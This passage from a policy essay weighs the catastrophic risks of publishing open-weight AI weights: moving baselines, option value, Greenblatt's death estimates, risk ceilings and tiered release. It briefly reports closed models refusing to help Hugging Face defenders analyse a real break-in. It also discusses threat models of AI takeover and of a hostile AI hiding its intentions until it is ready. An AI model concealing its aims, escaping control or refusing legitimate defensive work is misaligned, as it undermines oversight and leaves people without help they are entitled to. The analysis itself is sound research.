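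The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor slows the weakening of safeguards but doesn't stop it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 90%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 91% and still be more protective, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. If the competitor later fell to 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81%. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent this, but OpenAI has not defined "meaningfully", and it would apply the condition separately each time.

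Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this process a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each decision looks reasonable but nobody tracks the total risk. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and many others respond at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns about gradual increases and notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against a stable baseline.

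Transport engineers in Europe also compare new systems with existing ones, but the GAMAB principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They mention a closer precedent in biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may seem to add relatively little risk. However, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

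### Changes in the wording

Developers can also move a baseline by editing their policies. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly by how much AI had sped up AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. In September 2025 it replaced those years with "historical rates" as the baseline. If those rates come to include years in which AI was already doing much of the research, the same pace of progress will count as a smaller acceleration.

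Zhu found that in early 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a slightly different text under the same version number. The original applied to models that matched or exceeded frontier capabilities, while the replacement applied only to those that exceeded them. This change matters more for open weights because nobody can supervise the users of an open-weight model, so one that only equals the best closed model can still add considerable risk.

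Meta's second framework changed the response to a "high" risk rating from withholding the model to deploying it with safeguards. Meta announced the change publicly and required strong additional evidence that the safeguards would withstand attack. Developers that publish weights would struggle to provide this evidence because users can remove most safeguards. A strict reading of the rule would therefore still exclude most open releases of high-risk models.

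Across seven developers, Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under a strict standard, the companies did not identify 64% of all material changes in their own accounts. Under a lenient standard, which accepted a vague mention, they did not identify 30%. Under the strict standard, the companies were also less likely to announce weakened commitments than strengthened ones.

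The 75% figure overstates how much the policies have weakened overall because it leaves out the many new commitments. It also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. The coding relied heavily on AI models, and no independent human coder checked it. Counting edits also doesn't measure risk, since one important change could outweigh fifty trivial ones. Still, tracking the total increase in risk requires knowing which baseline each company used and when it changed, and the companies' announcements often don't include this information.

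### A cyber verdict that has aged

An assessment can also go out of date while its wording stays the same. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, assuming that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically.

Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best systems. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best systems on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are one example of what open-weight models can now do.

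If the gap stays that short, people will be able to run today's best hacking capabilities on their own hardware within about six months. Until then, defenders can use closed models to find and fix software flaws. That may be enough time to protect a browser that updates itself, but it will not help much with a hospital scanner that nobody has updated since it was installed.

The institute's estimate concerns capability. It does not show how many criminals use open-weight models, how often they succeed against defended systems, or how much damage they do. It also does not directly contradict the 2024 verdict, which depended on the balance between attack and defence, because defenders may have gained as much as attackers. To find out, researchers would need to know how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws, how many organisations they break into, and how often open-weight models contribute.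 Even good data on ordinary break-ins would be little help in estimating the chance of an attack that shuts down a national power grid.

The assessment should be repeated because its evidence came from models such as Llama 2, which few attackers would choose today. A finding about those models does not apply to GLM-5.3 just because both have open weights. Kapoor and colleagues deserve credit for stating their assumptions, which lets readers see which ones to check. If they had only rated the risk "low" in 2024, readers in 2026 could not tell from the rating that it might be outdated.

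The danger from a single model can also grow after its release. Suppose an open-weight model adds 0.02 points to the yearly risk of an epidemic when it is released. Two years later somebody connects it to better tools, and its contribution rises to 0.08 points. Because there is no new release, nobody assesses the change, and the extra 0.06 points go unrecorded. The next developer then includes them in its post-AI baseline, which makes its own model look less dangerous.

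Even a developer that modifies its own model may not reassess it. Under a footnote in its current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model it fine-tunes or compresses from one below its High threshold. Zhu points out that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this provision. The provision sensibly avoids repeating tests after every minor update, but a long series of these updates can produce a considerably more capable model.

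### The value of waiting

A developer that publishes weights today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that losing this chance is a reason against making an irreversible decision, even for someone with no particular aversion to risk. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of wild land. An owner can leave a valley alone and still build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building.

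Suppose a model would provide benefits of $100 million a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing the weights in either year would cause an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The developer can publish now, or spend the first year on tests that reveal whether the model is dangerous. In millions of dollars, the two options are worth

$$\text{publish now: } 2 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1{,}500 = 50, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

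Waiting is better than publishing now or never publishing, because the developer loses the first year's benefits but avoids publishing a dangerous model. If waiting were not an option, publishing now would be better than never publishing, because 50 is more than zero.

Waiting has value only if the developer learns something. It would learn very little from a year without a catastrophe elsewhere, so the information has to come from experiments. If its tests caught only half of dangerous models and never rejected a safe one, waiting would be worth $20 million, less than publishing immediately. In this example, the delay is worthwhile only if the tests catch at least about 71% of dangerous models. That standard is hard to meet when nobody knows how people will modify a model after its release.

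The developer can also reduce the benefits lost by waiting. If it offered the model as a closed service during the first year, and this preserved $60 million of the benefits without adding risk, waiting would be worth $150 million. In practice the service would carry some risk, but the developer could shut it down.

The value of waiting shrinks if other developers are going to publish anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a competitor immediately releases an equivalent model, in which case this developer's choice affects neither the benefits nor the harms. The choice matters only in the remaining 10% of cases, so publishing now is worth $5 million and waiting is worth $9 million. Waiting is still worth more because the competitor's release duplicates the model's benefits as well as its harms. People who argue that "somebody else will release it anyway" tend to discount only the harms.

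But the advantage of waiting has fallen from $40 million to $4 million, so the developer would prefer to publish now if being first would bring in more than $4 million in extra business. Its competitors can make the same calculation, and each may rush because it expects the others to.

Waiting is most useful to a developer that is well ahead, because no competitor is about to publish an equivalent model. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its "highly capable" models. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This commitment applies only to models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the company expects that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether they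 will soon match its model.

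## Should rare catastrophes made likelier by withholding weights also count?

An assessment that counts rare catastrophes from publishing weights should also count any that become more likely when developers withhold weights. The formula for marginal expected loss already includes both, since a release that makes some catastrophe less likely lowers the total. But catastrophes from withholding weights are hard to assess because the people who warn about them have described them in much less detail than an AI-assisted pandemic.

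### Power, shared flaws and lost research

Defenders of open weights mention three main ways that withholding weights could make a catastrophe more likely. A few companies or governments could gain dangerous power because only they control advanced AI. Many systems could fail together because they all depend on one model. And outside researchers without weights to study could miss a serious flaw in AI systems until it is too late to fix.

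Kapoor and colleagues make early versions of all three arguments in their 2024 paper, but they present them as benefits of openness, not as ways to avoid a catastrophe. They object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable. They compare dependence on one model with Meltdown and Spectre, attacks on flaws in widely used processors that exposed a huge number of computers at once. They also note that several kinds of safety research need the weights, and that companies regularly retire closed models, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments.

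They qualify most of these claims. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and few developers publish that data. Open weights are unlikely to reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing. The paper sets aside AI takeover, so it does not consider whether outside safety research could help prevent it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), extends the argument to catastrophes. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including bans on open weights. To illustrate the danger of a shared flaw, they cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Such policies can also fail suddenly if someone leaks a model's weights, and they conclude that nonproliferation might make catastrophic risks worse. They concede that open releases could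 make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

In July 2026 dozens of companies signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The programmer who blogs as antirez accepts that AI could cause human extinction, but thinks the danger comes from a few chief executives making choices for everyone, not from open models.

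The risk of concentrated power can also count against openness, because authoritarian governments can download weights too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his main concern is that such governments will use AI to gain permanent military superiority. He wants to limit China's access to chips and does not propose a ban on open weights. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, but treats North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people as a more central risk than terrorism.

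### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is the most explicit attempt to weigh the two sides. It considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, a level of capability that Anthropic had just said it could not rule out in its closed model Claude Opus 4.

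He guesses that publishing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. He compares this with a world where nobody publishes models at this level and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The figure therefore covers all such releases together, and a single release would add less if others had already happened.

Most of the expected deaths in his estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of his total must come from a larger increase, from deadlier pandemics, or from attacks that inspire others. He mentions the heavy tail of pandemic deaths and the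 danger of copycat attacks, but does not divide the total between them.

Greenblatt's estimate is at least in a plausible range, at about twice the roughly 50,000 extra deaths implied by Righetti's scenario for AI-assisted epidemics. One commenter on the post calculated that epidemics since 1900 have killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year, or 2.36 million people at today's population. Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4% to that toll.

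He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which brings the estimated damage to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since they would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as closed services. If these were the only considerations, he would consider the releases harmful.

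The risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%, changes his answer. He expects most deaths from AI to come from later systems that can do all human intellectual work, because a takeover could kill most or all people and end human control over the future. A small effect on takeover risk could therefore outweigh a large number of deaths from misuse. Open weights could reduce that risk by letting outside researchers retrain models freely, study versions that do not refuse requests, and examine their internal workings. They could also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks would help against both takeover and coups carried out with AI.

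Greenblatt does not estimate how much open weights would reduce the risk of takeover, but his other figures show how little would be enough. He expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the reduction needed to offset one year of deaths from misuse is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0012\%$$

A year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered the expected share of people killed from 20% to 19.9988%.

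But if open weights *raised* the expected share by the same 0.0012 points, they would double the loss of life. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. A contributor to the discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* worries that publishing the weights of a sufficiently advanced model would make most measures against takeover impossible to apply consistently. Greenblatt is probably right that safety researchers benefited from the open models of 2025. But his conclusion depends on that benefit exceeding the effect of faster progress, which is much less certain.

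He thinks the benefits of releasing models at this level probably outweigh the deaths, but he will not campaign for it, because the deaths are a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. He advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against it either, partly because open models are popular and a fight over them would be politically damaging. He still calls such a release a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision. He says developers should test for biological risk, remove virology data from training and press for better screening of DNA orders.

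He also expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about biological weapons, but thinks open weights will probably also be harmful once models can greatly accelerate research on them. The case for release would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, or if governments and companies were handling the risks well. Anyone applying his conclusion to a new model has to check these conditions first.

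### How one more catastrophe can reverse the answer

In an invented example, publishing a model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If an assessor also counts a catastrophe that would kill four billion people, her result depends on what she assumes about that catastrophe.

| Effect of release on the yearly chance of the larger catastrophe | Change in expected deaths from it | Total effect of release |
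|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,000 more deaths |
| lower by one in ten million | 400 fewer | 600 more deaths |
| lower by one in a million | 4,000 fewer | 3,000 fewer deaths |
| higher by one in a million | 4,000 more | 5,000 more deaths |

The answer changes when the release lowers the chance of the larger catastrophe by one in four million. Nobody could check such a figure against experience, because by the earlier calculation it would take about three million disaster-free years to rule out a yearly rate of even one in a million.

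The assessor may also be unsure whether release raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe. If she thinks a rise and a fall of one in a million are equally likely, the two cancel out, and the release again adds 1,000 expected deaths. She would have to be more than 62.5% sure of the fall to expect the release to save lives on balance. The mere possibility that closure or release could cause a much worse catastrophe does not justify that much confidence in either direction.

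### Are these routes as specific as misuse?

The 2024 framework asks people who warn about misuse for a detailed threat model. The routes from closure would not meet that standard yet.

| Route to catastrophe | How it would happen | Change in probability | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic after release | a person or small group completes a series of known steps | somewhat more than 0.1 points a year, on Greenblatt's guess | about 30 million deaths, on the same guess |
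| Concentration of power after closure | a few companies or governments control advanced AI; the later steps are vague | no estimate | no estimate |
| Many systems failing together | someone attacks a flaw in a model that they all use | no estimate | no estimate |
| Less outside safety research | a dangerous system escapes human control because nobody found its flaws | no estimate of the effect of closure | up to nearly everyone |

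The signatories of the July 2026 letter hold their own warning to a looser standard than they set for warnings about open models. They want protections against open models to follow "real and demonstrated harms", but they give no probability or size for the single points of failure they fear. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* calls the threat that restrictions pose to innovation and liberty greater than the security risk of open models, but estimates neither. Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent because they reject such probabilities on both sides.

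Still, the lack of a numerical estimate doesn't justify ignoring catastrophes caused by withholding weights, just as it wouldn't justify ignoring a pandemic. The risk from shared flaws is probably the easiest to assess better, because an investigator could count how many hospitals or power companies rely on one model and ask what would happen if it failed. Users can also lose access quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop non-Americans from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took them offline for everyone (Dawn, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*). Users quoted in the article complained of disruption and unreliability, which fall far short of catastrophe.

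Publishing weights does not guarantee diversity either. If most businesses build on the same popular open model, they may share its flaws, and the developer cannot repair downloaded copies. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted both positive and negative effects of open weights on market concentration.

The size of these risks also depends on who is withholding the weights. A worldwide ban on open-weight models could concentrate power and stop a lot of outside research. A single company keeping one model private has much less effect when people can already download similar models. So if a developer argues that its release adds little misuse risk because equivalents exist, it cannot also claim that the release does much to prevent a monopoly.

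### Can closure be undone?

A developer can publish withheld weights later, which is part of the value of waiting. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies legal protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation, so weights would be withheld only for a planned period.

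Withheld weights can be released later, but the consequences of withholding them may be permanent. A government that had used closed AI to seize lasting control would have no reason to publish the weights. Safety research that wasn't done in time cannot prevent a takeover. So the option of releasing weights later favours waiting only while somebody is still willing and able to release them. This is a good argument against permanent closure, but a weak one against a delay of a few months.

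Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that withholding weights gains much time, estimating in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions delay wide access to a capability by a few months at most. They agree that restricting access might help in the short run, but argue that if governments rely on restrictions and neglect other defences, the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail. That added harm comes from the neglect, which a government could avoid by strengthening its other defences during the delay.

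The blogger Scott Alexander sees more value in a short delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that if closed models were safe and about six months ahead, they could warn people about dangerous open ones and help prepare for them. Like Greenblatt, he treats takeover differently from misuse, but his reason is that a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare in advance. He expects misuse to begin with smaller attacks that would frighten governments into acting, so he would wait for such an attack before fighting over open weights.

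He supports this partly by noting that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. That describes a typical attack, but the concern is the rare one that starts an epidemic. He also admits that AI might improve so fast that no warning attack happens in time. If people attempted one such attack a year on average, at independent times, a given year would have about a 37% chance of passing without an attempt. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent, which would make a warning more likely but also lead to more attacks.

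### How quickly open weights help defenders

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because those requests contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

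The attackers were closed OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and the models that refused to help the defenders were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. It is good evidence that open weights can help defenders quickly, but the model helped staff understand a break-in that had already happened. Providers of closed models could solve much of the problem by giving trusted security teams versions that do not refuse. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safeguards.

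Defence against a pandemic is slower than software repair. A company can fix a flaw in its software within hours of finding it, but human bodies are a roughly fixed target, as *Some thoughts on open-source AI* points out. Greenblatt thinks better screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk at the level he considers, but such screening doesn't require open weights. Open weights may still help researchers design vaccines or detect outbreaks, but a benefit that arrives years after the release would not offset the added risk in the meantime.

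## How could an assessment give rare catastrophes more weight?

Most proposals for giving rare catastrophes more weight keep the marginal comparison and add something to it, such as a limit on total risk or an estimate of deaths. Most still require someone to judge how likely an unprecedented disaster is, and mainly change who makes that judgement and when.

### A ceiling on total risk

The simplest addition is a limit on absolute risk. A developer could publish a model's weights only if the release added little risk *and* the total afterwards stayed below a ceiling:

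$$R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{baseline}} \le m \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{with release}} \le C$$

Here $m$ is the largest increase a single release may cause, and $C$ is the ceiling on total risk. The ceiling addresses risk creep, in which many small increases build up. In the earlier example, ten releases each raised the yearly chance of a million-death epidemic by a fifth, starting from 0.1%. A ceiling of 0.3% would allow the first six and block the seventh, which would raise the chance to 0.36%. The developer could not avoid the ceiling by splitting the seventh release into two smaller ones, because the ceiling applies to the total.

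However, the seventh developer would be restricted because of risks that the other six created. If permission goes to whoever publishes first, every developer has a reason to hurry. A regulator could instead divide the allowance among companies, as governments do with pollution permits, but it would then have to announce how much pandemic risk each company may create.

Once the total has passed the ceiling, the rule also needs an exception for models that would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is already 0.40%, and a new model would help defenders enough to lower it to 0.39%. Read strictly, the rule forbids that release, even though refusing new releases can only stop the total from growing, not bring it down.

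The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls for companies or regulators to decide first how much risk they would tolerate, which is close to setting a ceiling on risk. The Frontier Model Forum's objection to fixed baselines applies to ceilings too, since developers who respect the limit could fall behind others who ignore it.

### Tolerance levels set by regulators

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator could set limits on estimated harm in advance. The developer would write out the steps by which its system could lead to harm, then estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be, in units such as deaths or dollars. Independent experts would audit the work, and the regulator would permit deployment only if the estimates fell within its limits.

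Estimating risk from capability scores would fill the main gap in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which ended with the scores. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a risk estimate. A regulator could also set stricter limits for larger disasters. Suppose it tolerates a yearly probability of 0.1% for an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, but only 0.001% for one with at least 10 million. A model that creates probabilities of 0.05% and 0.01%, respectively, would exceed only the limit for the larger epidemic, and a single rating of "low" would hide this.

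The regulator would have to choose its statistic carefully. Financial firms often use *value at risk*, the loss they expect to exceed only, say, 5% of the time. It doesn't measure how bad those 5% of cases are, so analysts also calculate the average loss within them, called *conditional value at risk*. In Righetti's scenario for AI-assisted epidemics, the 95th percentile was 305,000 deaths a year, and the average of the worst 5% of simulations is about 600,000 by the lognormal approximation used earlier. If the regulator limited only the 95th percentile, a change could make those worst cases deadlier without breaching the limit.

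Tolerance levels alone do not stop risk creep, because the regulator would judge one system at a time. It would still need a limit on the total risk from all systems.

Engineers in other dangerous industries use pass-or-fail tests, sometimes alongside probability estimates. Nuclear regulators require proof that a plant can survive a fixed list of severe accidents. Analysts also estimate probabilities for thousands of other accident sequences. This method spread after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that the older approach had struggled to predict. Aircraft manufacturers must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them.

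Touzet and colleagues want both kinds of evidence for AI, and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet. The take-off test shows only that a plane survives one particular failure, so a plane that passes could still crash. Touzet and colleagues also concede that AI developers cannot yet supply such proofs, because they do not fully understand the inner workings of the systems they train. Even if they could, a proof about a model published with open weights would not cover the versions that other people make from it. A government could more easily apply a pass-or-fail test outside the model, by checking whether DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders even when the buyer has expert advice.

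This approach would require a lot of skilled work from developers, auditors and regulators, much of it to estimate quantities such as the number of would-be attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to speculative probabilities applies here, though less strongly to epidemics than to human extinction. Touzet and colleagues reasonably leave policymakers to set the tolerance levels, but those levels would determine the outcome in most cases.

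### Asking underwriters to price invented disasters

To bring unprecedented disasters into the estimate, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should invent catastrophes and another, made up of insurance underwriters, should estimate their probability and cost. The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes one detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
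2. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they watch for real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for invented and real events into a revised estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government describes a hypothetical attack, with an exact date and place, and asks them to estimate their losses. But that exercise mainly concerns the damage if the attack happens. For AI, the underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, which is harder than estimating the damage.

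Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters separate so that a frightening story does not automatically produce a high estimate. Writers may be drawn to dramatic plots, but a sceptical underwriter can assign them a probability close to zero. The separation helps only if the underwriters are less prone to exaggeration than the writers. If they exaggerate too, their estimates could lead a regulator to ban something harmless, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average them with.

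The procedure estimates total risk, so to assess the marginal risk of releasing open weights, the underwriters would have to price each story twice, once with the release and once without. For the hypothetical Release B, they would have to distinguish a yearly chance of 0.01% from one of 0.02%, and probably no one can do this for an unprecedented event. The agency must also avoid counting the same disaster twice, since two stories about the same epidemic with different culprits may overlap. A story that specifies an exact date and street corner has almost no chance of coming true unless it represents a family of similar events.

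Because each round costs money, Carpenter and colleagues derive a rule that the agency should continue only as long as the next story is worth more than it costs. A story's worth includes better estimates, ideas for prevention and the value of keeping options open. They acknowledge that attackers might learn from the stories, so the agency may have to keep some private, which conflicts with publishing each one. They also warn that after many rounds an analyst may become overconfident and forget that some disasters haven't been imagined yet.

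Underwriters are useful partly because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but this incentive to be accurate is weak for rare catastrophes. If an underwriter charged a tenth of the right price for cover against a once-in-5,000-years disaster, probably no one would discover the error during the underwriter's career.

### Release in tiers

A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong estimate by not releasing the weights to everyone at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes matching the degree of openness to how much safety the developer has demonstrated. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank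 vet their users. Other researchers could experiment in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where they use the model without getting a copy.

Tiers let the developer study a model before a full release, which nobody can undo. A few thousand vetted researchers are also much less likely to include a would-be mass murderer than the whole internet is. But the download tier depends on every recipient keeping the weights secret, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. A sandbox is safer in this respect, though some research on altering models needs the weights themselves.

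Özcan and colleagues accept that tiers require ongoing spending on infrastructure and monitoring, and that some future models might never qualify for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access. People who fear concentrated power will see that as a serious drawback. Contrary to what Casado wanted, the proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a release is safe enough before opening the next tier. If nobody can show that a very small risk is absent, a strict regulator could keep a harmless model restricted for years.

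One company's tiers also achieve little if another company publishes an equivalent model. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons-related skills, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. Still, cases like this are why they want common standards, with government AI safety institutes leading the work on thresholds and tests.

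### Scrutiny that depends on the closed frontier

Testing every open-weight model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss would be wasteful. Under the rule by which Tse and colleagues match scrutiny to a model's distance from the best closed models, a model ahead of them needs an outside audit and continuous monitoring, one at the same level goes through standardised tests, and one well below can pass with a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. The advantage is that small developers avoid most of the burden. But the frontier moves, as this invented example on a 100-point scale of dangerous capability shows:

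| Year | Best closed model | New open-weight model | Scrutiny based on distance | Above a fixed danger line of 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | light | no |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | light | no |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | light | yes |

The open-weight model stays 20 points behind every year, so it never gets more than a light check, even after it crosses the danger line. The scrutiny rule therefore has the same moving-baseline problem.

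The rest of the framework partly corrects for this. Tse and colleagues also set fixed "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable in areas such as biology and hacking, and a model that crosses one falls into their red zone. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, and they advise developers to review periodically whether the growth in capabilities has shifted the right threshold. The moving frontier therefore affects how thoroughly a developer tests a model, but it doesn't change what counts as dangerous. However, a developer who runs only a simplified evaluation may not notice that its model has crossed a red line. A fixed trigger for full testing would solve this. In the example, any model expected to score above 50 could get the full tests, however far behind the frontier it was.

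The framework also leaves some of the largest possible losses out of its list of risks. Tse and colleagues do not cover loss of control over AI systems because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Because the framework again requires evidence first, an assessor who wanted to count rare catastrophes from loss of control would have to go beyond it.

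### Monitoring first: the NTIA report and the EU code

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US government's main policy document on open weights, kept the marginal test and added monitoring. NTIA advised against restrictions only for the systems available at the time, and it advised the government to watch for growing risks and be ready to impose restrictions if it found them. To gather evidence, it recommended research, standards and, "if appropriate", compulsory audits and disclosures, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. These would apply to both open and closed models.

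Including closed models was sensible, because a dangerous capability in a closed model is a warning that people will soon be able to download a model that has it. This kind of monitoring addresses the problem of assessments going out of date. But a release can't be undone, so the trigger for action has to be something that can be observed before the release, such as a test result.

Supporters of open models mostly liked NTIA's report. Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed its broad approach, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, highlighted its finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. Someone worried about rare catastrophes could object that this finding again puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but NTIA did at least propose to look for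 the evidence.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NTIA to write the report, as NTIA's request for public comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. This removed one source of information for any monitoring programme, because the order had also required developers of advanced models to report to the government. The advice not to restrict open weights could remain in effect without the order. By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues could find no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST. A senior White House adviser had also publicly supported American leadership in open weights by then.

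The government can still intervene abruptly, as it did with Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, but a similar order would have little effect on weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it calls on signatories to model systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They define risk modelling as tracing how a system could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Under that definition, a finding that the system resembles its rivals would not be enough.

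According to Tse and colleagues, the EU rules also make a company responsible as a provider if it modifies a released model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk. This should catch a business that builds a much stronger version of an open-weight model, but it is unlikely to catch an anonymous user who removes the safeguards and uploads the result.

### Expected loss or the least bad worst case?

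All these proposals still need a rule for making a decision from the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, which means treating the certain loss of 1,000 lives as just as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a million. Many people would accept the certain loss to avoid risking a million deaths. Some favour a precautionary rule that ignores probabilities. Under the best-known version, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

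In this example, a developer's model would save 300 lives a year through better medical software. Without the release, the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills a million people is 0.10%. The table applies both rules to the release under different assumptions about what the model does for attackers. For simplicity, the 300 lives are saved whether or not there is an epidemic.

| Effect of publishing | Change in expected deaths | Choice by expected loss | Worst toll if published | Worst toll if withheld | Choice by least bad worst case |
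|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance of the epidemic rises to 0.12% | 100 fewer | publish | 999,700 | 1,000,000 | publish |
| chance of the epidemic rises to 0.20% | 700 more | withhold | 999,700 | 1,000,000 | publish |
| a new epidemic with 10 million deaths becomes possible, at one in a billion a year | about 300 fewer | publish | 9,999,700 | 1,000,000 | withhold |

The precautionary rule is a poor way to give rare catastrophes more weight, because it depends only on whether a catastrophe is possible, not on how likely it is. If the release doubles the chance of the epidemic, the rule still favours publishing, because the epidemic was already possible and the worst case is no worse. If the release creates a new danger with a probability of one in a billion, the rule opposes publishing, even though that means losing 300 lives a year. Meta's condition that a model "uniquely enable" a threat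 had much the same flaw.

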